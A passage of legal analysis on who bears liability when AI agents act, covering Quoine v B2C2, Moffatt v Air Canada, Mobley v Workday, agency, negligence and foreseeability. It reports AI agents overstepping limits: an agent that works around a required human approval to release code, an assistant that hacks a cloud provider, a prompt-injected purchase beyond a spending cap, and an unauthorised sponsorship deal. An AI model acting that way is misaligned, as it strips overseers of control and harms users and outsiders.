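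Attribution in this sense only links the output to a person rather than a machine. Its legal consequences depend on other law, and the guide makes clear that Article 7 does not displace agency law. A court applying the Model Law could therefore still ask whether the person who used the system was acting for someone else.

Article 8 is an optional provision on unexpected actions. It starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its automated system's output, then makes an exception. The other party cannot rely on an action if two conditions are met:

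- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The guide applies the Article 8 exception to programming errors and third-party interference, as well as to surprising output from a system that is working as designed, so the exception would cover a planted instruction. The firm would still have to meet the first condition, which is difficult because prompt injection is a known weakness of AI agents. Some members of IMDA's group made a related argument that, because people already know AI agents behave in unexpected ways, anyone who uses one might be taken to have foreseen and accepted the risk. If courts accepted that reasoning, Article 8 would protect almost nobody who uses an AI agent. The exception would keep some purpose if courts instead asked whether the user could have expected this particular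 kind of order.

Businesses can also decide this in advance by contract, because their agreement overrides Article 8. The May 2026 draft of *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute had not approved it.

### Quoine v B2C2 and the law of mistake

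Both the American statute and the Model Law leave many questions to the law of mistake. The leading case on how that law applies to automated trades is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, failed to update some security credentials, so its system could no longer obtain outside market prices. IMDA recounts that software belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, then sold the cryptocurrency Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that the court, by a majority of four to one, held Quoine liable for doing so.

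Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, which can undo a contract if one side was mistaken and the other side knew it. Computers had made the trades without anyone watching, so the majority looked to the person who had programmed B2C2's software. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the majority asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the software's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. The relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the contract was formed. The later part of that period matters because, as *Algorithmic Contracts* explains, the doctrine also covers a programmer or user who discovers that others may be mistaken and leaves the program running to exploit them.

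B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, had no such plan. When he discovered the trades, he emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", which Asia Law Network cites as evidence that he had no sinister intent. The doctrine of mistake therefore did not apply, and the trades stood.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He thought it obvious that such a trader could only have seen trades at 250 times the market rate as the result of a "gross and unintended" breakdown. IMDA quotes the passage in which he uses that phrase.

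Neither test works well for an AI agent. The majority's test assumes that software is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, so the programmer's expectations are a fair guide to what it will do. An AI agent may make choices that no programmer or user considered. IMDA points out that the company in control could then disclaim responsibility simply because the behaviour was unexpected. It is also unclear whose knowledge would count when a model developer, a system provider and a user have all shaped the software. Mance's test does not require identifying a programmer, but under it a contract's validity depends on what a court later considers commercially reasonable, which is hard for businesses to predict.

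The firm would probably lose under either test if the price was normal. The outcome depends on what the seller's side knew, and an ordinary order-taking program is not designed to exploit mistaken buyers. A reasonable trader would not see an obvious breakdown in a $48,000 order for packaging. The result changes if the seller planted the instruction in order to trigger purchases, because it would then have intended to profit from the mistake.

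UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule on how to establish a person's state of mind when an automated system acts, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later decisions

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death and asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that he could claim the reduced fare after travelling, but its answer linked to a page with the opposite policy, as DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* recounts. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and called it "still just a part of" the airline's website, a passage that the legal scholar Low (2024) singled out.

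The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, a tort. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it negligently gave him inaccurate information through the chatbot, and that he lost money by relying on it. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports damages of $650.88.

The case therefore supports the view of software as a tool, but the tribunal did not decide that a chatbot can bind a company to a contract. The difference could matter if a company had tested its chatbot thoroughly. The company might defeat a negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable care, but this would be no defence if the chatbot's promise had become a term of the contract. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, also told fellow academics that the decision analysed the problem only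 superficially.

When Venable reviewed the law in April 2026, American courts had not directly addressed how agency rules apply to AI agents. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity that August points towards the tool view, since the court treated the user of the shopping agent as the person who had accessed Amazon's computers. But the court was interpreting an anti-hacking statute and did not decide who is bound when such an agent buys the wrong thing.

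### The $48,000 order under each approach

Under agency law, the firm is not bound by the order unless the seller establishes some form of authority, estoppel or ratification. If the software is instead treated as a tool, the order binds the firm from the outset unless the firm has a reason to escape it. The table shows how this difference affects four versions of the purchasing example.

| Facts | Agency rules applied by analogy | Software as a tool |
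|---|---|---|
| The firm had registered the AI agent with the seller as a buyer and mentioned no limit | The firm probably owes the price, through apparent authority | The firm owes the price |
| The seller had never dealt with the firm and saw only a valid payment | Apparent authority is doubtful, so the seller may need estoppel | The firm probably owes the price |
| The seller knew of the $5,000 limit | The firm is not bound unless it ratifies the order | The firm must rely on mistake, or on Article 8 where a country has enacted it |
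| The firm learned all the facts and chose to keep the goods | The firm probably owes the price, through ratification | The firm owes the price, and keeping the goods weakens any claim of mistake |

Agency law and Article 8 differ most in the third version. Under agency law, a seller who knows of the limit cannot rely on apparent authority. Under Article 8, the firm must also show that it could not reasonably have expected the order. A firm that knew its AI agent was vulnerable to planted instructions might therefore escape the contract under agency law but not under Article 8, though it could still argue mistake.

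Because the firm resold the goods for $18,000, the seller could argue that the firm accepted the benefit of the order and so ratified it. The firm has a good reply if it first objected to the order, told the seller about the planted instruction and resold the goods only to limit the loss. If it said nothing until after the resale, a court could more easily infer that it had decided to keep the bargain.

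On the original facts, the seller may not have known about the limit or the planted text, so the firm would probably bear the $30,000 loss under the tool approach. It would also bear the loss under agency law if it had given the seller good reason to trust the purchasing agent. Otherwise, unless estoppel or ratification applied, the seller would normally have to repay the $48,000 and could claim the goods or their value in return.

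A business can reduce this uncertainty in advance. IMDA gives the example of a company whose staff review its AI agent's purchases weekly and whose supplier contracts let it cancel any purchase within that week. Such a term would have let the firm return the packaging whether or not the purchasing agent had authority to buy it, but the seller had sold the stock as non-returnable.

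## Work passed on to another company's AI agent

The purchasing agent received the planted instruction from a sourcing agent that another company runs. If a human buyer at the firm had asked an outside broker to find suppliers, a court would ask whom the broker represented and who was liable for the broker's mistakes. The law of sub-agency deals with those questions for people and companies, but software cannot legally appoint a broker or act as one.

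### When a legal agent may appoint another

Section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency covers a legal agent who appoints someone else to do part of the job. The person appointed is a sub-agent if the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for that person's conduct. Suppose the firm hires a buying company, which engages a local broker as a sub-agent. The broker is a legal agent of both the buying company and the firm, so purchases within the broker's authority bind the firm. If the broker is careless, the firm can hold the buying company responsible.

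The buying company needs actual or apparent authority to appoint the broker. The firm may give permission expressly, or a court may infer it from trade custom or the nature of the work. A company can only act through people, so anyone who hires one normally accepts that its employees will do the work. Permission to hand the job to a separate business is harder to infer, especially if the firm chose the buying company for its judgement. Without permission, the broker generally cannot bind the firm, and the buying company bears the consequences of engaging the broker.

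The result is different if the buying company only recommends the broker and the firm appoints it. The broker is then the firm's own legal agent, and the buying company is not responsible for the broker's conduct, though it might be liable for a careless recommendation. English law also makes a legal agent responsible for a sub-agent, but there is usually no contract between the sub-agent and the principal. If the broker were a sub-agent, the firm would therefore sue the buying company, which could then sue the broker.

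Many businesses that work for others are not their legal agents. Contracts often call these businesses "independent contractors", but that label does little to show whether a business is an agent. An estate agent and a plumber may both be independent contractors, yet only the estate agent represents the client to others. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, explains that under § 1.02 of the Restatement the parties' description of their relationship does not decide whether it is one of agency. Chang also cites a federal appeals court that contrasted the "minimal level of control" needed for agency with the much greater control that makes a legal agent an employee.

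| Position of the second company | Can it bind the firm? | Who answers to the firm for its mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent of a legal agent that the firm hired | Yes, within its authority | The legal agent that appointed it, and often the sub-agent too |
| Independent contractor with no power to represent the firm | No | The contractor, under its contract or in negligence |
| Supplier of a tool | No, because the firm itself acts through the tool | The supplier, but only for defects, carelessness or broken promises |

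An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot hold any of these positions. When one AI agent hands a task to another, a court therefore has to look at the companies behind them and what each agreed to do for the other.

### Who is principal to whom

A firm may run every AI agent in the chain itself, with one planning the purchase, another comparing offers and another paying. Only one legal person is involved, so there is no sub-agent. If the $5,000 limit gets lost between the agents, the mistake is internal to the firm, much as if one department had garbled a message to another. Any claims the firm has are against the companies that supplied the software.

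The firm could also be at fault for how it set up the chain. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, compare a careless choice of AI agent to negligent hiring. Once that AI agent starts choosing others for parts of the job, they think negligent supervision is the more likely claim. They also point out that some tasks should not be passed on, such as those involving trade secrets or personal data, and that an AI agent may not recognise these tasks without clear instructions.

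In another kind of chain, the firm's AI purchasing agent calls an AI agent that a vendor runs under a contract with the firm. The purchasing agent is not a legal person, so it cannot appoint the vendor as its sub-agent. Any appointment has to come from the firm, through its contract or its settings. If the vendor negotiates and buys in the firm's name, it may be the firm's own legal agent. If it only returns a list of prices, it is more likely to be an independent contractor or the supplier of a tool.

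True sub-agency becomes possible when the vendor brings in a third company. Suppose the vendor is the firm's legal agent and its software passes the negotiation to an AI agent run by a specialist abroad. A term allowing the vendor to use subcontractors may authorise this, and the vendor is then responsible to the firm for the specialist. If the contract does not mention subcontractors, a court would look for a trade custom that allows the delegation, but one is unlikely to exist yet for AI agents. Without one, the specialist would have no authority to act for the firm, even if its software held a valid token for the firm's account.

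An AI agent can also send work to another company's agent when the two companies have had no earlier dealings. Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google released in 2025, lets an AI agent read a published description of what another agent does and send it a task. Publishing such a description is closer to advertising a service than to agreeing to represent everyone who uses it. The firm sending the tasks can stop, but it has no right to direct how the other company carries them out. Neither company is therefore likely to be the other's principal, and the line of authority ends where the task leaves the sending firm's systems.

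The exchange might still create a contract, even if no person reviewed it. A company could attach terms to its AI agent's replies and argue that the firm accepted them by continuing the exchange. But a contract to supply information does not make the supplier a legal agent.

### Mobley v. Workday

A central issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American case on the point, is whether a software vendor is its customer's legal agent or only the supplier of a tool. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the recruitment platform that Workday supplies to employers, and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. The three main federal statutes he relied on define an employer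 to include "any agent" of an employer.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the claims about the software's discriminatory effects go ahead. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She also rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. On his factual allegations, which she had to assume were true at that stage, employers had handed Workday their traditional function of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguished between delegating to "an automated agent versus a live human one".

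Lin also explained that, under this reasoning, if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's legal agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same would be true of a company that supplied the email service for sending rejections.

She was concerned that responsibility could otherwise disappear when an employer handed over a decision. At the hearing she asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be held liable as a legal agent, it seemed nobody would be liable.

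The ruling is harder to reconcile with the ordinary definition of agency, which requires the principal to have control. Lin noted that Mobley had not alleged that customers tightly controlled Workday. She used this to distinguish an earlier decision protecting individual supervisors, whose employers already control them closely. She based her finding of agency on the function that employers had delegated, the wording of the statutes and earlier discrimination cases.

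Chang argues that the Restatement supports the same result. Employers keep a right of control because they can end the contract, switch off features, audit the results or override a rejection. A principal also does not have to control a legal agent's professional judgement, and does not lose the right of control by not using it. But customers of almost any software can cancel it or ignore its output, so the spreadsheet vendor might satisfy this version of the control test too.

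Chang separates the two kinds of vendor by a different measure, "decisional weight", meaning how far the employer leaves the decision to the vendor in practice. If recruiters are free to reject a recommendation but almost never do, the vendor has in effect made the decision. A company that publishes an AI model for others to run on their own systems is not those users' legal agent, because they have delegated nothing to it. The distinction is workable, but it depends on evidence about how each customer uses the product.

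In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the federal age claim as a group (a "collective"). She treated the use of Workday's AI recommendation system "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" as a single policy affecting all of them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this approval as a "low bar". The court looks more closely when the employer later asks it to break up the group, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Chang reports that Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

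A ruling in June 2026 widened the case. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin let claims under California law go ahead even when both the applicant and the job were outside the state, because Workday had allegedly acted from its Californian headquarters. Lawyers on the law firm Duane Morris' podcast, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, explain that she also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customer would be. Under California law, a legal agent performing employment functions can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

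Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions. On 10 November 2026 it opposed the plaintiffs' request to bring wider class claims and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday contended that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could assess agency only job by job. It also said the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone, or decided, on the evidence, that Workday was a legal agent.

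*Mobley* therefore gives outsiders an argument for suing the company to which a deployer has handed a decision. Its effect on commercial disputes is less certain. The discrimination statutes expressly extend to "any agent", and courts read them broadly to protect job applicants, but the law of sales has no equivalent wording. Lin also did not decide that Workday could make contracts for its customers, or that it promised anyone that it had authority to act for them.

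### The implied warranty of authority

That kind of promise matters to a seller whose buyer has exceeded their authority. Under § 6.10 of the Restatement, a person who claims to make a contract for someone else, but lacks the power to bind them, impliedly warrants that power to the other side. The person can be liable even if they were neither careless nor dishonest. In *Collen v Wright* (1857), which established the rule in England, a land agent agreed to let a farm on terms that its owner had not authorised. He honestly believed that he had authority, but his estate still had to compensate the would-be tenant.

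Compensation includes the benefit the seller expected from the contract. If a human buyer had placed the $48,000 order and the firm was not bound, the seller might take back stock worth $18,000 and claim the remaining $30,000 from the buyer. The seller would have no claim if the firm ratified the order, the seller knew the buyer lacked authority, or the buyer had given notice that they were not vouching for their authority. The seller would also have no claim if apparent authority bound the firm, because the buyer would then have had the power to bind it.

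An AI agent cannot give this warranty, so the seller needs a company to hold liable in the agent's place. The firm is not a suitable substitute. If the order was the firm's own act, the seller can sue on the contract and does not need the warranty. If it was not, the firm still gave no warranty, because it did not claim to act for anyone else.

The company that supplied the purchasing agent is a better candidate in some cases. A supplier that only licenses software to the firm makes no claim to the seller about whom it represents. But a supplier might instead run the purchasing agent as a service, place orders through its own account, tell sellers that it is buying for a named customer and take a commission. A human broker who did this would give the warranty, and a court could adopt Lin's reasoning that automation does not change the function performed. *Agents Aren't Agents* lends some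 support by arguing that only the service provider could plausibly be a legal agent.

Even then, the supplier could avoid liability by stating on each order that it does not vouch for the customer's authority. Sellers could refuse such orders or ask the customer to confirm them. The supplier's contract with the firm might also require the firm to reimburse the supplier for any claim by a seller, so the firm would bear the loss after all if it had the money.

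Few sellers would need this substitute, because the contract will often bind the firm anyway. If the court applied agency rules, the seller most likely to need it would be one that had never dealt with the firm before.

### Liability for acting together

A claimant who cannot establish that one company was another's legal agent may argue that they acted together. Section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, on people "acting in concert", makes a defendant liable for harm from someone else's wrong in three situations:

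- The defendant commits a wrong with the other person or as part of a common design.
- The defendant knows that the other person's conduct is a breach of duty and gives substantial help or encouragement.
- The defendant gives substantial help towards a wrongful result, and the defendant's own conduct is separately a breach of duty to the victim.

In *Simmons v. Homatas*, for example, an Illinois court applied the section to a club whose staff had ejected a drunk customer and brought him his car.

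In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) develops a theory of harm by AI agents that takes § 876 as its legal starting point and combines it with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of planning. For Bratman, people share an activity when each intends that they do it together, their plans fit together, they respond to one another, they stay committed, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Two people painting a house together meet these conditions, unlike two strangers who happen to paint opposite sides of it.

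Yao uses Bratman's conditions to find where the work departed from what the user had authorised, with the system's logs as the main evidence, but does not argue that AI agents meet them. Yao says that current systems cannot form shared intentions or take part in common knowledge, and can only give an impression of cooperation by adjusting to feedback and breaking a goal into steps. The framework covers one person working with one AI agent. Yao mentions communications among several agents only as a future problem that will complicate the evidence.

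One of Yao's cases shows how the method works. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the aim of getting into Davos, but had never accepted a plan that included the sponsorship.

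Yao compares this AI agent to an independent contractor, because Heyneman set the goal and the software chose the means. Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. Yao would therefore hold the developer, tool provider or deployer responsible if it had allowed such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. However, a user who knowingly gave the software blanket power to pay might share the responsibility.

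The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a victim can sue a human contractor but not software. Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place by likening it to someone who equips a contractor with dangerous tools, but this is an argument about negligence or a defective product. Second, the contractor rule concerns torts, and the sponsorship was a contract. A contractor with authority to sign can bind a client to a contract just as an employee can, so the rule does not settle whether Heyneman owed the 24,000 francs.

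Section 876 itself works well when people use AI agents to carry out a plan they have made. If the seller and the sourcing company agreed to plant instructions and share the proceeds, they had a common design, and it does not matter that software sent the messages. The section works much less well when each company has merely connected its AI agent to an open protocol, because sharing a technical standard is not an agreement to do anything wrong. The two agents may exchange dozens of messages and adapt to each other's replies, but their owners may never have heard of each other.

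Liability for knowing help also requires a person with the relevant knowledge. A company could be liable on this basis if it discovers that its sourcing agent is passing on planted orders and leaves the agent running, but not if it knows nothing of this.

The rule on separate breaches is the most useful where no human shared a plan, because it requires neither an agreement nor knowledge of the other person's wrong. The claimant must still prove that the company breached its own duty, which is also the main difficulty in an ordinary negligence claim. The claimant benefits because one company may then be liable for harm that several caused, although it might be able to recover part of the money from the others.

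### Claims over the sourcing agent

In the purchasing example, the firm's rights against the sourcing company depend mostly on whom that company was working for. If the firm had hired it to search the market and negotiate on the firm's behalf, subject to the firm's directions, the sourcing company was probably the firm's legal agent. *Mobley* provides some support, because choosing which suppliers to put forward is work that a buyer's own staff would otherwise do. The sourcing company would then owe the firm a duty of loyalty, which would bar it from secretly taking commission from the seller. It would also owe a duty of care. Subject to their contract, the firm could claim the $30,000 for breach of that duty if a careful company would have removed the planted text before passing on the offer.

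The same position would help the firm if the text had entered through another company. Suppose the sourcing company had delegated part of the negotiation, with the firm's permission, to a specialist, which carelessly passed on the planted instruction. If the specialist was a sub-agent, the sourcing company would be liable to the firm for that carelessness even if its own staff had done nothing wrong. If the specialist had only sold the sourcing company a price feed, the firm would normally have to show that the sourcing company had itself been careless, for instance by not checking the feed, or had broken its contract.

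Sellers might instead pay the sourcing company to find them customers, which could make it their legal agent. The law generally treats what a legal agent knows about the principal's business as known to the principal. The firm could use this rule to contest the seller's claim for the price if someone at the sourcing company knew that the offer contained a planted instruction. It could argue that the seller must be treated as knowing this too, and so could not reasonably have believed that the order was authorised. This argument fails if a stranger planted the text and nobody at the sourcing company noticed.

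If the two AI agents met through an open protocol, the sourcing company was probably nobody's legal agent in this purchase. To recover its loss from the company, the firm would need to show that the company owed it a duty of care, which is difficult when the loss is purely financial. The seller would have no claim against the sourcing company for breach of warranty of authority, because the sourcing agent only supplied an offer and never claimed to be buying for the firm.

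## Harm to outsiders: vicarious liability and negligence

When Alice's personal assistant broke into the cloud provider Z to fetch her document, it exposed the files of people who had never dealt with Alice or with Company Y, which supplied the assistant. These outsiders have no contract to sue on, so they need a claim in tort. They could claim vicarious liability, arguing that a company should answer for the assistant as an employer answers for an employee. Or they could claim negligence, arguing that Alice or one of the companies was careless.

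### Employers and disobedient employees

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it took care and forbade the conduct. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus. The company had ordered its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because the driver was doing his job, however badly.

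The employer is not vicariously liable if the employee has departed from the job, which an English judge in 1834 called "going on a frolic of his own". In a more recent case, an auditor with a grudge against his employer, the supermarket chain Morrisons, published the payroll records of nearly 100,000 colleagues. His job had given him access to the records, but the UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. Under a similar American rule, § 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employee acts outside the scope of employment when following an independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve the employer at all.

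Suppose Company Y had employed a human assistant for Alice, and he had hacked Z to get her into the class, with no grudge or private aim. A court might still find hacking too remote from the job of making bookings, but Y could not avoid liability merely by showing that it had banned illegal activity.

### Why vicarious liability does not reach software

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another person's tort, so it cannot cover the acts of software. Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took this view in the final version of its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, which the Taskforce published in July 2026. It covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind courts, but Whittaker reports in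 *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that judges have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

An employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who uses AI carelessly. If an office manager gives an AI agent the company's master password and leaves it unsupervised, the manager may be negligent, and the employer is then liable for that negligence. This does not help a claimant when the employee made a sensible request and the software did something unexpected.

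The final statement, unlike the January draft, also discusses non-delegable duties, which an organisation cannot discharge by hiring someone else to do the work. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) traces the modern rule to *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a schoolgirl suffered a brain injury during a swimming lesson run by a contractor. If an organisation owes someone such a duty and outsources an integral part of its work, it is liable to that person if the contractor does that work negligently.

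The Taskforce gives the example of an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals in England, using an outside company's AI diagnostic tool. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the Trust could probably not avoid liability by arguing that the tool was defective. It would have to pay the patient and then claim a contribution from the developer.

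The rule in *Woodland* is hard to apply to this example because it requires negligence by the contractor. A diagnostic tool can miss a tumour even though its developer took every reasonable precaution, and there is then no negligence by the contractor for which the Trust could be liable. A court could avoid the problem by comparing the tool's output with what a competent radiologist would have reported, but it would then be judging software by a human standard.

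Non-delegable duties are also rare and mostly protect people in the defendant's care, such as patients, pupils and prisoners. The people whose files leaked from Z were strangers to Alice and Company Y.

### The case for treating AI agents like employees

Some scholars would extend vicarious liability to fill this gap. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, an article in the Osgoode Hall Law Journal, warns that people may be unable to trace harm from unintelligible and unpredictable machines to a human wrong, which would leave innocent victims to bear the loss. It proposes making deployers vicariously liable for harm that their machines cause in the course of deployment.

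The usual reasons for holding employers liable support this proposal. The UK Supreme Court listed them in 2012, in a case about abuse at a Catholic residential school. An employer is more likely than an employee to have money or insurance. The employee was acting on the employer's behalf, as part of its business and to some degree under its control, and the employer created the risk by giving the employee that work. Most of these reasons apply equally to a company that uses an AI agent, though its control over the software may be weaker.

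One difficulty with the proposal is deciding what would count as a wrong by the machine. A court could ask whether the same act would have been a tort if a person had done it. Breaking into Z's servers clearly would have been. But AI agents also make mistakes that no person would make, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a supplier's price list, and it is less obvious how the standard of a reasonable person applies to those.

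The deployer might also have wider liability than an employer. It could never argue that the agent was on a frolic of its own, so any limit would have to come from the phrase "in the course of deployment". Courts would need to decide whether that phrase covers, for example, a marketing agent that starts mining cryptocurrency. This is still an argument for changing the law, and in England it conflicts with the Taskforce's view of current law.

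### Duty of care

If vicarious liability does not apply, an outsider must prove that a person or company was itself negligent. This requires showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell below the required standard, that this caused the loss, and that the loss was not too remote.

Whether a duty of care exists depends largely on how close the defendant was to the person harmed. Singapore courts, following *Spandeck Engineering v Defence Science & Technology Agency* (2007), ask whether harm to the claimant was reasonably foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was sufficiently close and direct ("proximity"), and whether any policy reason weighs against a duty.

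The Taskforce illustrated the English position with the example of a radiologist, who owes her patient a duty of care whether she reads a scan with the naked eye or with AI. The developer of her scan-reading application may also owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect and likely to cause harm. But A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce thought the developer of the general-purpose model behind such an application was unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because people can use such a model in so many ways.

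An application developer that has issued updates to address risks is more likely to owe a duty of care, because it has taken some responsibility for those risks. This could discourage developers from fixing their products. A&O Shearman thinks a developer would still be unwise to hold back an update, since doing so makes harm more likely and could itself be a breach if a court found a duty anyway.

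Planted instructions also raise the question of whether a company must protect outsiders from someone else's wrongdoing. The Taskforce thought a developer or deployer was unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of AI. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the Taskforce made exceptions for AI that was "obviously dangerous" and for a defendant that had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the facts would have to be for liability to arise. The Taskforce compared the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage.

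The second exception fits a deployer better than a model developer. A company that connects an AI agent to its payment account, knowing that the agent reads strangers' messages, can cap payments or require approval for large ones. The maker of the underlying model may not know the account exists.

### Breach of the duty

A defendant breaches its duty if it does less than a reasonable person in its position would have done. The Taskforce applied this standard mostly to professionals. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thought that professionals are probably in breach if they do not properly check whether an AI system is suitable for the task, and that failing to oversee the system's outputs is likely to be negligent.

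That view of oversight would demand a lot of companies that use AI agents, because much of an agent's value comes from acting without a person checking each step. Singapore's working group suggested matching human involvement to the risk. Under its approach, software could handle routine tasks and flag exceptions, while a person would authorise more significant decisions.

An approval step is only useful if the AI agent cannot get round it. One member of the group described an agent that had fixed a bug and was ready to release the new code. The head of engineering had to approve any such change, but he was off work in another time zone. The agent found a workaround and released the code without his approval. A court might find the company careless for relying on an approval step that its own agent could bypass, at least once such workarounds were well known.

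The group disagreed about how much to expect of model developers. Some members would limit developers' responsibility to testing and safeguards against general risks, such as false output, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts, and leave deployers to deal with the risks of each use. Others replied that developers have the most control over their models, so they should build strong protections and tell everyone else about the remaining dangers. IMDA also notes that it is hard to set any standard for an autonomous system, because its developer has deliberately left the detailed decisions to the software and it is unclear how much more the developer should have specified.

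### Causation

The claimant must normally show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. If Company Y failed to test its assistant, but proper tests would not have revealed any tendency to hack, its failure to test did not cause the losses.

The but-for test can fail when several defendants are at fault. The Taskforce imagined two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other run by an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river. Together they raise the pollution to a harmful level, which neither would have done alone. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain that English courts can hold each defendant liable in such cases for making a "material contribution" to the damage. So far courts have used this principle mainly in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, but two companies whose AI agents together overload a third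 company's servers would be in much the same position as the waste plants.

A later wrong by somebody else can also break the chain of causation. In the purchasing example, the sourcing company would argue that the person who planted the instruction was the real cause of the loss. The firm would answer that a careful sourcing company would have removed the planted text, so that person's wrong does not excuse the company's failure to do so.

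### Foreseeing the harm and foreseeing how it happens

For harm to count as foreseeable, a defendant need only have been able to foresee the type of harm, not how it came about. Defendants will often argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI agent did, but in many cases that argument fails for this reason.

The leading case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), which Singapore's courts follow. Workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him badly. He recovered damages because it was foreseeable that a child would burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was unforeseeable.

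Members of the Singapore group applied the same reasoning to a company that deploys an AI trading agent. The company may have no reason to expect the agent to steal from other users' accounts, but it can certainly expect financial losses, if only from bad trades. It could therefore be liable even though theft caused the losses.

The example depends on describing the harm very broadly. Bad trades lose money for the company's own clients, while theft takes money from strangers. A negligence claimant must show that harm to someone in their position was foreseeable. Courts have also defined types of harm more narrowly than "financial loss". In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a worker. His employer could have foreseen burns from a splash, but the Court of Appeal treated an eruption as a different kind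 of accident and rejected his claim. Liability for harm caused by AI agents will depend heavily on how broadly courts describe the type of harm.

American courts often put the question differently. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–AI Interactions*, cites a textbook that treats carelessness as a legal cause of an injury if the injury was "among the array of risks" that made the conduct careless. Leaving a payment credential with an AI agent is careless because the agent might spend money wrongly. If it does, the exact sequence of messages that led to the payment should matter little.

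Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, defends a similar position for personal injuries. He expects developers to argue that an injury was unforeseeable because its causal path was novel, complex or obscure, and he thinks courts would misplace responsibility if they accepted this. His argument is strongest for familiar injuries, such as those in a road accident, where the harm is easy to classify even if the software behaved strangely.

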